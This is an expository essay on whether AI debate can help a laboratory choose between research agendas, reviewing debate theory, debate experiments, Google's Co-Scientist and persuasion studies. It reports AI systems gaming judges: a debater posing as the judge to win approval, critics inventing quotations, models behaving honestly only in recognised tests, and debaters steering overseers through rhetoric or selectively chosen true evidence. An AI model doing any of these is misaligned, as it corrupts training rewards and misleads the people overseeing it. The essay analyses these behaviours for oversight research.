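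When debate is used for training, a judge's bias, such as a weakness for agendas that promise a result within the year, can distort the reward, and no later outcome will correct it. Developers could calibrate judges on questions with clear answers, such as whether a program contains a bug, but that skill may not carry over, just as the auditors who could check accounts could not spot fraud. A laboratory also can't simply replace the judge with a formula. Formulas often beat experts when cues are weak, because they are consistent, but Kahneman and Klein note that building one requires a measurable criterion and a body of similar cases.

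### Completed research as a test bed

Bowkis and colleagues suggest getting known answers from research that was completed after a model's training data ended. The experimenter has the results, but the model cannot have read them. They propose giving agents the notes, drafts and code from a finished project and measuring how well the agents continue it compared with people. They would also use weaker models with earlier cutoffs, because more research has been completed since those cutoffs.

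The same material could test debate. Two models could argue over which of two finished projects had the larger effect, before a judge who had heard of neither project. An experimenter could run hundreds of these debates in a week, which would solve the problem of small numbers and average out much of the bad luck in individual projects.

Delay would remain a problem, because a model whose training data ended two years ago allows only two years of hindsight. An older model allows more, but it is also a weaker debater, so the result may not apply to current systems. Experimenters would also have to exclude projects whose results leaked early through talks or drafts, and find judges who know the field well enough to follow the arguments but have not heard how the projects turned out.

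The missing counterfactual is harder to fix. Somebody chose to fund and finish every completed project, so the test has the same gap as the personnel manager's records. Comparing two completed projects helps, and including failures from a laboratory's internal files would help too. But the known answer is usually what a project found. Whether the project was worth doing also depends on what the same people would have done instead, which the files do not record.

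Such a test would therefore work best for rejecting bad judges. If a judge cannot predict the results of finished experiments better than chance, even after a debate, we have little reason to trust its choice between agendas A and B. A judge that passes has shown that it can forecast results, which is one part of that choice. Bowkis and colleagues also propose tasks that experts can grade and non-experts cannot. That would work for a flawed proof, but experts disagree about agendas A and B, so the test would measure only how often the judge agreed with the expert who wrote the answer key.

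## What the theory of debate covers and what research strategy adds

A laboratory that will never have enough outcomes to test its judge might rely instead on a mathematical proof that honesty wins under certain debate rules. It could then trust those rules without a track record. Computer scientists have proved several results of this kind since 2018, all for idealised debaters and an idealised judge. These results help with choosing between agendas A and B only if that choice resembles the problems in the proofs.

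### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The program alone can answer the questions in the class P. If one powerful agent can offer it a solution to check, it can also handle NP, the class of questions whose answers are easy to verify once found. Letting a second agent object extends the program's reach to the next level of problems, and each further reply adds another level. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, the program can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a turn limit.

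Another is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are really 78,498. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and because her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge checks that the two counts add up in each round, and then checks that one number.

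Irving and colleagues describe these results only as analogies. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge answers the last question correctly. Debaters can use the same halving method to settle what a simulation will show after an enormous number of steps, but only if the simulation is deterministic. This limits the method's use in forecasting whether a research agenda will succeed, because success depends partly on chance and the debaters have no single sequence of events to split in half.

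### Flaws that nobody can find

In the counting game, Bob has to know which half contains the error. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported on tests in which people acted as debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

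Suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into intervals, and says that none of the intervals contains a factor. Both debaters know that some interval does, but Bob can't tell which, so he will almost certainly challenge one that doesn't.

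Similarly, an experienced researcher may be fairly sure that a long plan for agenda A will fail, because plans like it usually do, but be unable to name the faulty step. Under the 2018 rules, she would lose to an advocate who could defend whichever step she picked. The judge cannot solve this by rejecting every argument that somebody doubts, because many sound plans are also long.

In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate as a way around the problem. The debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, which allows an honest debater with limited computing power to win. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short for an AI system may be far too long for it to write out in a form that people can judge. An advocate for agenda A, for example, would have to answer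 every plausible criticism of every forecast in advance.

### Letting a debater be unsure

The same three researchers later looked for a method that avoids writing everything out. In the version that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe, Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into a few subclaims.
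2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities that the subclaims are true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob is wrong, and says whether his probability is too high or too low.
4. They continue with that subclaim in the same way until the judge can settle what is left. Alice gains if she has identified the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more for a larger error. Along the way, the rules also reward her for spotting inconsistencies between his successive estimates.

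Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob's estimate is only slightly off, so she gains little from the flawed argument. The experienced researcher could also express her doubts as probabilities.

But a dishonest Bob could now attack a good argument by casting a little doubt on everything. To prevent this, an honest Alice needs a ρ-stable argument, meaning that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. For example, if the question is whether most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do, then ρ is 4. If the conclusion needs all q subclaims, ρ is q. With five necessary subclaims, a 10 per cent chance of error in each could make the conclusion wrong half the time.

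Alice loses on average when she has no stable argument, even if her claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, which makes sense if rejecting an answer means doing nothing. But when a laboratory rejects the case for agenda A, it funds agenda B or leaves its compute idle, and neither is obviously safer than funding A.

The proof's history is also a reason for slight caution. An early preprint defined stability wrongly, which led to an error in the main theorem, and three researchers who then joined the paper found and fixed it. The corrected proof, from July 2026, shows that for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who holds her to a low average score. But the procedure it uses to construct Bob needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody could run it, and training would have to find such a Bob some other way. The bound on Bob's computation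 also contains a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) improves on this. In its protocol, Bob can win outright by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure. If Alice's original answer is false, she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of times the debaters break a claim down. This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average.

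They give an example in which a claim is true if most of 99 papers are correct and support it. If Alice says two thirds do, ρ is about 4. With three levels of this kind, about 4³ = 64 debates give a good chance of catching a false claim, while checking everything would take 99³ = 970,299 judgements. If she says only 50 of the 99 do, one bad paper could reverse the result. Then ρ is 50, and the number of debates rises to 125,000. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning it can ask people questions but cannot use knowledge of how they reach their answers. This lower bound assumes that every final question is different.

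### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits of a debate and its input the judge must inspect. They call the smallest number that suffices the debate query complexity. Suppose Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob means, then checks that step's output against its two inputs. For a computation with m steps, the judge reads at most log₂ m + 3 bits.

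More generally, a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length is enough for every problem in PSPACE and for a slightly larger class. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 for an input of a million bits. The exact number depends on the computation, and their formula gives a limit of 43 for one with a trillion steps.

This efficiency again comes from assuming that Bob has unlimited computing power and can always find the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when debaters have limited power, or when the judge must supply human values. Their judge also does very simple work, such as checking whether "true and false" gives "false". A laboratory may need to ask its judge only one question about agenda B, but that question could be much harder, such as whether honesty training will work on models that don't exist yet.

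### Breaking down the choice between A and B

To use any of these protocols, the debaters must break the choice into smaller questions. For a choice between interpretability (agenda A) and honesty training (agenda B), those questions might be the following.

| Subquestion | What the judge could check | What would still need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Did the pilot studies find what their reports claim? | Data, code and transcripts | Whether the studies measured the right thing |
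| Will A's tools work on models two years from now? | How well they worked on earlier models | Whether future models will differ in ways that matter |
| Will honesty carry over to tasks that nobody can check? | Results on tasks that are hard but still checkable | Whether the pattern continues beyond them |
| Would another laboratory do the work anyway? | Publications and announced plans | What competitors will really do |
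| What would more compute for A add to what B will achieve? | Overlap between the two plans | How valuable the remainder is |
| How much do lies told now matter compared with later dangers? | Almost nothing | The relative importance of the two |

Only the pilot studies lead to questions like those at the end of the counting game, and they do so only partly. The forecasts cause a further problem, because the guarantee for an honest prover assumes that she can answer every subquestion correctly, and neither debater knows how models will behave in two years. They could argue about what today's evidence suggests, but the judge would then have to decide how strongly it supports each side, which is most of the original problem.

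The debaters also need a rule for combining the answers. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on a simple rule, such as a majority vote, before the debate starts. Nobody has such a rule for research agendas. If agenda A is worth funding only when its tools keep working, no competitor builds them first and developers use them, the case for it depends on all three conditions and is as unstable as possible. A points system would make the case depend less on any one condition, but the debaters would first have to agree on the points.

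Close decisions are unstable under almost any rule, and a laboratory is most likely to want a debate when a decision is close. If the two agendas really are about equally good, a mistake matters little. But they may seem equal only because nobody knows much about either, and then the wrong choice could matter a lot.

### When the judge is wrong about the small questions

Bowkis and colleagues identify two gaps in existing methods of scalable oversight. The table illustrates one of them, which is that some subquestions will still require difficult judgement. In their example, researchers deliberately train a model to have some fault (a "model organism"), and the judge must decide how relevant an experiment on it is to whether a new model is scheming. If the judge gets this wrong, any safety assessment that relies on the experiment may be wrong too.

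They still think breaking a question down is useful if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole. This seems likely for parts of the choice between A and B. A judge who doesn't know which agenda is better can probably tell whether the tools worked on last year's models.

However, high average accuracy on small questions is not enough, because a debate doesn't end on a random one. Suppose a judge would answer 95 out of 100 possible final questions correctly. The judge would be wrong 5 per cent of the time if the final question were drawn at random, but far more often if a dishonest debater knew the other five and could steer the debate towards one of them. The proofs assume that the judge's answers are correct, so they don't address this problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human input among the problems that future protocols should address.

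### Ten studies that share an assumption

The other gap concerns evidence whose errors are correlated. Suppose ten studies all find that honesty training works, and each had a 0.8 probability of finding this if agenda B is sound and a 0.4 probability if it isn't. Each result is twice as likely if the agenda is sound (a likelihood ratio of 2). If the studies are independent, the ratios multiply to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a judge who began 50 per cent sure that agenda B is sound should end up 99.9 per cent sure.

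Now suppose that all ten studies assume that models behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use. This assumption holds with a probability of 0.8. If it is false, the models recognise the tests and act honestly in all of them, so every study is favourable whether or not the agenda is sound. The likelihood ratio becomes

(0.8 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.2) ≈ 0.286 / 0.200 ≈ 1.4

and the judge should be only about 59 per cent sure. In fact, ten successes in a row are weaker evidence here than three, which give a ratio of 2.4. As the successes accumulate, it becomes more likely that the studies could not have failed. After ten, the probability that the shared assumption is false has risen from 20 to 82 per cent. Eight successes and two failures would make a much better case for agenda B, with a ratio of about 28, because the failures would show that the models were not simply passing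 every test.

An opposing debater could expose this and would have a strong incentive to. The debater would only need to say that all ten studies used tests that a model might recognise, and quote a line from each methods section. A judge could confirm this in minutes without reading all ten papers. But the opponent must first doubt the assumption, and not every connection is this easy to see. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be correlated even when no two of them are, so an opponent who compares papers in pairs may miss it.

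Once the judge knows about the assumption, the weight of the evidence depends on how likely the assumption is to be true. If it is 99 per cent likely, the ratio is about 12, and if it is 99.9 per cent likely, the ratio is about 98. Few people could say which of these probabilities is right for a claim about how models behave. The judge also needs to know what the studies would have found if the assumption were false. If each study would then have been favourable 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the ratio would be about 67 instead of 1.4. One debater can therefore defend a ratio of 1.4 and the other a ratio of 67, even if both report every study accurately.

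Prover-estimator debate partly handles this, because Bob gives probabilities for combinations of answers and can say that several subclaims are likely to fail together. But the debate then follows just one subclaim, and the judge checks one answer at the end, so nobody directly checks whether Bob is right about the connection. Bowkis and colleagues also consider having an agent select a few key papers, which would leave fewer correlations to work out, but the laboratory would then have to trust the agent's selection.

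The opponent's objection could still change what the laboratory does next. A single favourable study that did not depend on the shared assumption would have a likelihood ratio of 2, more than the other ten combined.

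## Experiments on AI debate, from known answers to research ideas

The theorems assume a judge who answers small questions correctly. Experiments can test what real judges do, but most use questions with known answers because researchers need those answers to check the verdicts. The results are weaker evidence about a choice between agendas A and B when the questions are less like that choice.

In the early experiments, the debaters could read a long text that the judge could not see. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer and has no opponent. This held for human debaters but not for GPT-4. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate also helped when the debaters were language models, and that it helped more when they were more persuasive. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out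 in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, so some of the advantage came from debaters finding evidence for the judge. On many of the tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also from 2024, the judge could see everything the debaters could, and there debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

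An overseer choosing between agendas A and B is partly in the position of those early judges. The debaters may have read hundreds of papers that she hasn't, and they can quote the relevant ones. But her choice also depends on future results, which aren't available to anyone yet.

### Code and puzzles that the judge can check

Elasky and colleagues gave the judge the whole problem and a stronger model's answer. A critic, running on the same model, said whether it agreed and why. The judge then decided whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy version, the model that gave the answer defended it, and there was no critic. Neither version required a model to defend an answer it disagreed with. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids.

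They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer for themselves.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judges who checked, consultancy → debate |
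|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the first gain fell to 7.3 points but remained significant.

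Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two failures, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it. When debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong answers, which is the more harmful mistake if the verdict is used as a training reward.

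Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds from the three successful pairings, 94 to 99 per cent of the verdicts stayed the same. On the coding tasks, a second adviser without a critic's role did not provide the same benefit. However, Elasky and colleagues based the two conditions on only five pairings, and the three successful pairings were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the pattern.

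Neither condition is easy to establish for research agendas. Testing whether a model is better than a research director at telling good agendas from bad would require outcomes that laboratories lack. The judge also can't check a forecast about agenda B the way she can check a program by running it on a test case. Elasky and colleagues name research ideation and experimental design among their long-term aims, but they leave open whether the benefit extends to those tasks.

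### Training debaters on mathematics

Those models had no training in debate, whereas the 2018 proposal was to train them on it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to debate competition-style mathematics problems. The model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was kept fixed throughout training and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the fraction of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remainder.

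For comparison, they trained Alice on the judge's approval without Bob, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They also trained her directly on the answer key, as an approximate upper limit. On problems held out from training, peak accuracy was 72.6 per cent without Bob, 74.7 per cent with him and 77.3 per cent with the answer key. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

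of the gap, or about two percentage points.

The bigger difference came after the peak. Without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising while Alice's accuracy fell. She learned to add remarks in which she posed as the judge or as Bob, and by 30 per cent of the way through training she was doing this about 90 per cent of the time. With Bob present, the judge stayed about as good at recognising correct answers, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. A laboratory training a model to propose research would have no answer key to use in deciding when to stop training, so this stability may matter more than the two points.

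It depended on limiting how much Bob could write. Without a limit, his criticisms grew longer and he won almost every time, because the judge tended to favour long arguments. This is judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented it, but Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will hack the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also acknowledge that the limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. In 150 words, a critic could say that ten studies of honesty training share an assumption, but could hardly explain why eight successes and two failures would be better evidence than ten successes.

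Even with the limit, Bob was not always honest. Under one version of his instructions, he was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded for winning, and by late in training he rarely conceded. Some of his objections were sound, while others were quibbles about the problem's wording. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, Bob began inventing quotations and claiming that Alice had misread the question.

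Letting Alice reply to Bob made up for much of the judge's weakness, though it hadn't helped the standard judge. So the finding that later rounds add nothing may hold only for judges who can check the answer themselves. Judges of research agendas usually can't, so they may need the reply.

In a separate test, Bob was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. He learned slowly, although he could learn to classify solutions accurately when that was his only task. A model might likewise recognise the better research agenda and still fail to persuade the overseer.

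This is one positive result in a domain with clear answers. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which Alice's counterpart also became more accurate, but critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. They note that the model could already solve most of the experiment's easier problems before training, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it artificially. Researchers could see the hacking in both cases because they had the correct answers, but if Alice had proposed research projects, her rising approval would have looked like success.

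### Claims outside the judge's expertise

A research director often has to judge claims that she can't work out herself. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgment on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about their topic, for instance that supersonic airliners had never existed.

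Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned answers in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change.

The contrast between debate and consultancy is weaker than it looks. The experiment's 507 participants were spread over five conditions, and the percentages fit a debate group of 92 people and a consultancy group of 80. With groups this small, a nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily arise by chance. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The result is decent evidence that debate corrects mistaken people, but much less evidence that it leaves them better informed than a single adviser would.

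Judges were more often correct when they were confident. Across the two conditions in which people read a debate before answering the question it addressed, 61 per cent of all verdicts were correct, compared with 74 per cent of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An overseer could therefore give more weight to confident verdicts and look for further evidence on the rest. It is unclear whether this would work for research forecasts, because people may find it easier to judge how confident to be about a historical fact than about a forecast.

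Combining the verdicts of several judges also helped. When Carro and colleagues weighted each judge's vote by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

The results with AI judges were mixed. Without any planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, which may have been chance, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The stronger models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate had little to add. A judge can't have memorised the answer to a question about next year's research, so debate may help more there than it did here. But the results also show that debate can lead a weak model to abandon a correct answer.

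A laboratory might try to fix this with a panel of AI judges. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with beliefs set by prompts, judges who held a minority view after the debate gave it up 16.5 per cent of the time when it was correct and only 8.6 per cent of the time when it was wrong. In panels of different models, judges gave up correct minority views less often than wrong ones (11.1 against 27.8 per cent), and discussion improved accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from using different models. Still, a laboratory that wants several AI opinions on agendas A and B should probably not get them all from one model.

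### A tournament of research hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist comes closer to research decisions, because it compares ideas whose value nobody knows yet. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a group of AI agents, all built on the Gemini 2.0 models, that take a research goal from a scientist and return a ranked list of hypotheses. The agents work in a loop:

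1. A generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, sometimes after simulating a discussion among experts.
2. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty.
3. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs. For the leading ones, it simulates a scientific debate over several turns and then decides which is better. Weaker hypotheses get a single-turn comparison.
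4. An evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or extending the leaders, and these must compete as well.
5. A meta-review agent looks for patterns in the reviews and debates, and adds its conclusions to the other agents' prompts.

The comparisons feed an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. Every hypothesis starts at 1200, and the winner of each match gains points at the loser's expense. In the standard formula, a hypothesis rated R₁ should beat one rated R₂ with probability

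1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

so a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 76 per cent of the time.

This is a looser kind of debate than the one Irving and colleagues proposed. Nobody trains two opponents to win, and the ranking agent both generates the debate and decides the result. If the agent overlooks an objection to a hypothesis, there is no separate opponent to raise it.

Gottweis and colleagues tested whether the debate helped by replacing it with a simple request to compare two ideas. They used pairs in which one idea was known to be correct. On 2,000 ordinary pairs, the two prompts did equally well with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the debate prompt did better with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 1,800 pairs of highly rated ideas, the debate prompt did better with both models. The debate prompt also almost eliminated a tendency to favour whichever idea came second. So simulating a debate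 can improve a model's comparisons, particularly close ones, but this test again required a known answer.

### Why a rising rating does not mean better ideas

Gottweis and colleagues took 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, and divided the hypotheses for each goal into ten groups, from earliest to latest. The best rating and the average of the top ten ratings both rose steadily from group to group. On 15 harder goals set by biomedical experts, Co-Scientist's ideas were eventually rated higher than those of other AI models and the experts' own best guesses.

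These ratings record what the ranking agent preferred. If it favours hypotheses with a detailed molecular mechanism, and the evolution agent keeps adding such details, later hypotheses will beat earlier ones and the ratings will rise, even if the later ones are no more likely to be true. Gottweis and colleagues note that the agents do not optimise the rating directly, but the system can still drift towards the ranking agent's preferences because the evolution agent builds on the winners and the meta-review agent gives the others feedback on what tends to win. Alice's approval rose in the same way while her mathematics got worse.

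The best evidence for the ratings comes from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Answers with higher ratings were correct more often, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4 per cent of questions. The ranking agent can therefore recognise good answers to exam questions, but this result doesn't show that it can recognise good research hypotheses.

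Gottweis and colleagues also built a test from 200 recent biology papers, in which the system had to rediscover a paper's hypothesis. They scored the reviews by AUC, the probability that a correct idea gets a higher review score than an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary reviews scored 0.521, and guidance from the meta-review agent raised this to 0.597. The reflection agent gave these published ideas an average of 6.1 out of 10 for novelty without web search, and 2.4 with it. These figures concern the reviews and not the debates, but they suggest that the models had little ability to recognise a correct research idea by thinking about it.

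Experts gave a more independent opinion on 11 of the 15 goals. They ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), without knowing which system had produced which. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give 2.5, and with only 11 goals the difference could easily be luck. The experts gave Co-Scientist 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Four AI judges, two of them from OpenAI, also preferred it on the full set of 15, so the preference isn't unique to Gemini, though models from different companies may favor the same kind of writing.

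Systems that automate research often lack outside checks. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 such systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that only 38 per cent reported any method of checking whether their results were new. Nine ran the whole research loop by themselves, but only one had an outside check on its results built into the loop, and it predates agents based on large language models. Ding and colleagues warn that some of their classifications are rough, since a second reader agreed less often about novelty and autonomy than about released code.

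### What the laboratory tests can show

Researchers did test some of Co-Scientist's ideas. In one project it proposed existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia. Oncologists chose five of 30 top-ranked candidates, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. It then proposed drugs with no earlier evidence against the disease. Experts chose three of these, and one, KIRA6, had an effect. In a project on liver fibrosis, drugs aimed at two of three chosen targets reduced scarring in miniature lab-grown livers.

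These results show that the system can propose drugs that inhibit the cells, but not that it ranked them correctly, because Gottweis and colleagues report no tests of low-ranked candidates. If three out of five drugs from the bottom of the list would also have inhibited the cells, the tournament contributed nothing. The ranking is even harder to assess because oncologists chose which of the 30 to try, so the successes may reflect their judgement.

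A fair test would draw candidates from the top and bottom of the list and hide their ranks from the laboratory. If 60 per cent of the top candidates work and 30 per cent of the bottom ones do, reliably detecting the difference would take about 42 of each, by the same statistical standard as the earlier calculations. Testing five of each would provide almost no evidence. If four of those ten candidates worked, a ranking with no value would still place at least three of the four in the top group about a quarter of the time.

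In another project, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched microbiologists' then-unpublished finding about how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria. This is better evidence for the tournament because the ranking put a correct idea first, but it is only one case. The microbiologists had also already chosen the question and knew that it had an interesting answer.

In all these projects, people set the goal and Co-Scientist ranked ways to pursue it, whereas the laboratory with agendas A and B still has to choose its goal.

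### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compared a judge's choice between two research directions with how those directions turned out. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits of debate training carry over to domains without checkable answers.

The missing experiment could use the pairs of completed projects described earlier, with their results hidden from both debaters and judges. Experimenters would randomly assign each judge to one of four conditions: the two proposals alone, a separate advocate for each proposal, the proposals with one independent critique, or a full debate. If only the full debate helped judges, the benefit would come from the exchange of replies. If one critique helped as much, a laboratory could use that instead of a full debate.

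Experimenters should also record which project the debating model would choose by itself. If the model chose better than judges who had heard it argue, debate would be losing information. If it chose no better than an unaided judge, the first of the two conditions that Elasky and colleagues found would not be met. A collection of finished projects could supply the roughly 356 cases per experimental condition calculated earlier, but one laboratory's major decisions could not.

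## Whether debaters could steer overseers toward a research agenda

If a laboratory makes too few major decisions to test its judge, it also makes too few to notice that its debaters favour one kind of research. A model might lean towards agenda A because its training data included more papers about interpretability, or towards agenda B to keep interpretability tools from exposing something it is hiding. Either way, it could steer the overseer without lying, by arguing in a style that people find convincing, choosing which true evidence she sees, or influencing which options she compares.

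### Persuasive style

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether presentation can change a verdict. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had language models debate which of two suspects was guilty. Both debaters had the whole story and were told not to invent facts. Liu and colleagues then had one side's speeches rewritten to add jargon, length or logical fallacies, or to emphasize the first information the judge received. The rewritten side accused the culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others, so the effect of the rewriting could be separated from the effect of being right.

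Each of 369 people read one debate and named a culprit. The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so the experiment doesn't show which of them work. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so they differed in more than style.

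A typical rhetorical technique probably has a smaller effect, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and none away from it. But training would select techniques in a similar way, because a debater rewarded for winning keeps whatever moves the judge. If a laboratory made ten close decisions a year, a shift of 8.6 points would change slightly less than one of them on average. That is a small effect in any one year, but the changes would all favour the same agenda.

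Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Speaking order seems to have had a larger effect than the rewriting, but it was fixed within each story, so the comparison is between two different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been easier. Only 30 per cent of judges could tell which side had the altered speeches. They chose that side less often than other judges did (48 against 63 per cent). Recognising the technique may have protected them from it, but they identified the side after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

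Current models are also more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 18,978 conversations, mostly about British policies. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who each did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. The AI models still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. In a separate test, AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

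Much of this advantage seems to come from volume. The AI models averaged 294 words per message, and the debaters averaged 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had made things up.

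These conversations had no opponent, so they show what a lone adviser might do to an overseer's opinion. An opponent could cancel some of the effect, but if both debaters can write without limit, the one who makes more claims may have an advantage. This is another reason for the word limits that Kenton and colleagues used to prevent judge hacking. The AI's effect faded from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This fading would not help a laboratory that had already used its compute, but an overseer could wait before committing the compute and then judge the case again.

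### Selective but true evidence

An adviser can steer even an overseer who reasons perfectly and knows what the adviser wants, without using any rhetoric. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge, and the numbers in that example also work for the choice between agendas A and B.

Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A is better, and funds whichever agenda is more likely to be better. Without further information she funds B. Her adviser wants A whatever the truth. It can design a pilot study as it likes, but it must commit to the design in advance and report the result honestly. Its best design always gives a favourable result if A is better, and gives one with probability 3/7 if B is better. Then

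P(favourable) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

P(A is better, given a favourable result) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

After a favourable result the overseer is exactly undecided, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the adviser prefers. (The adviser could ensure this by making false favourable results very slightly rarer.) So she funds A 60 per cent of the time, although A is better only 30 per cent of the time.

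She is right in 70 per cent of cases: the 30 per cent in which A is better, and 40 of the 70 per cent in which B is better. But she would have been right just as often if she had ignored the adviser and always funded B. The study is honest and informative, but it doesn't improve her decisions. In practice, an adviser might get this result by testing A's tools only on models where such tools usually appear to work.

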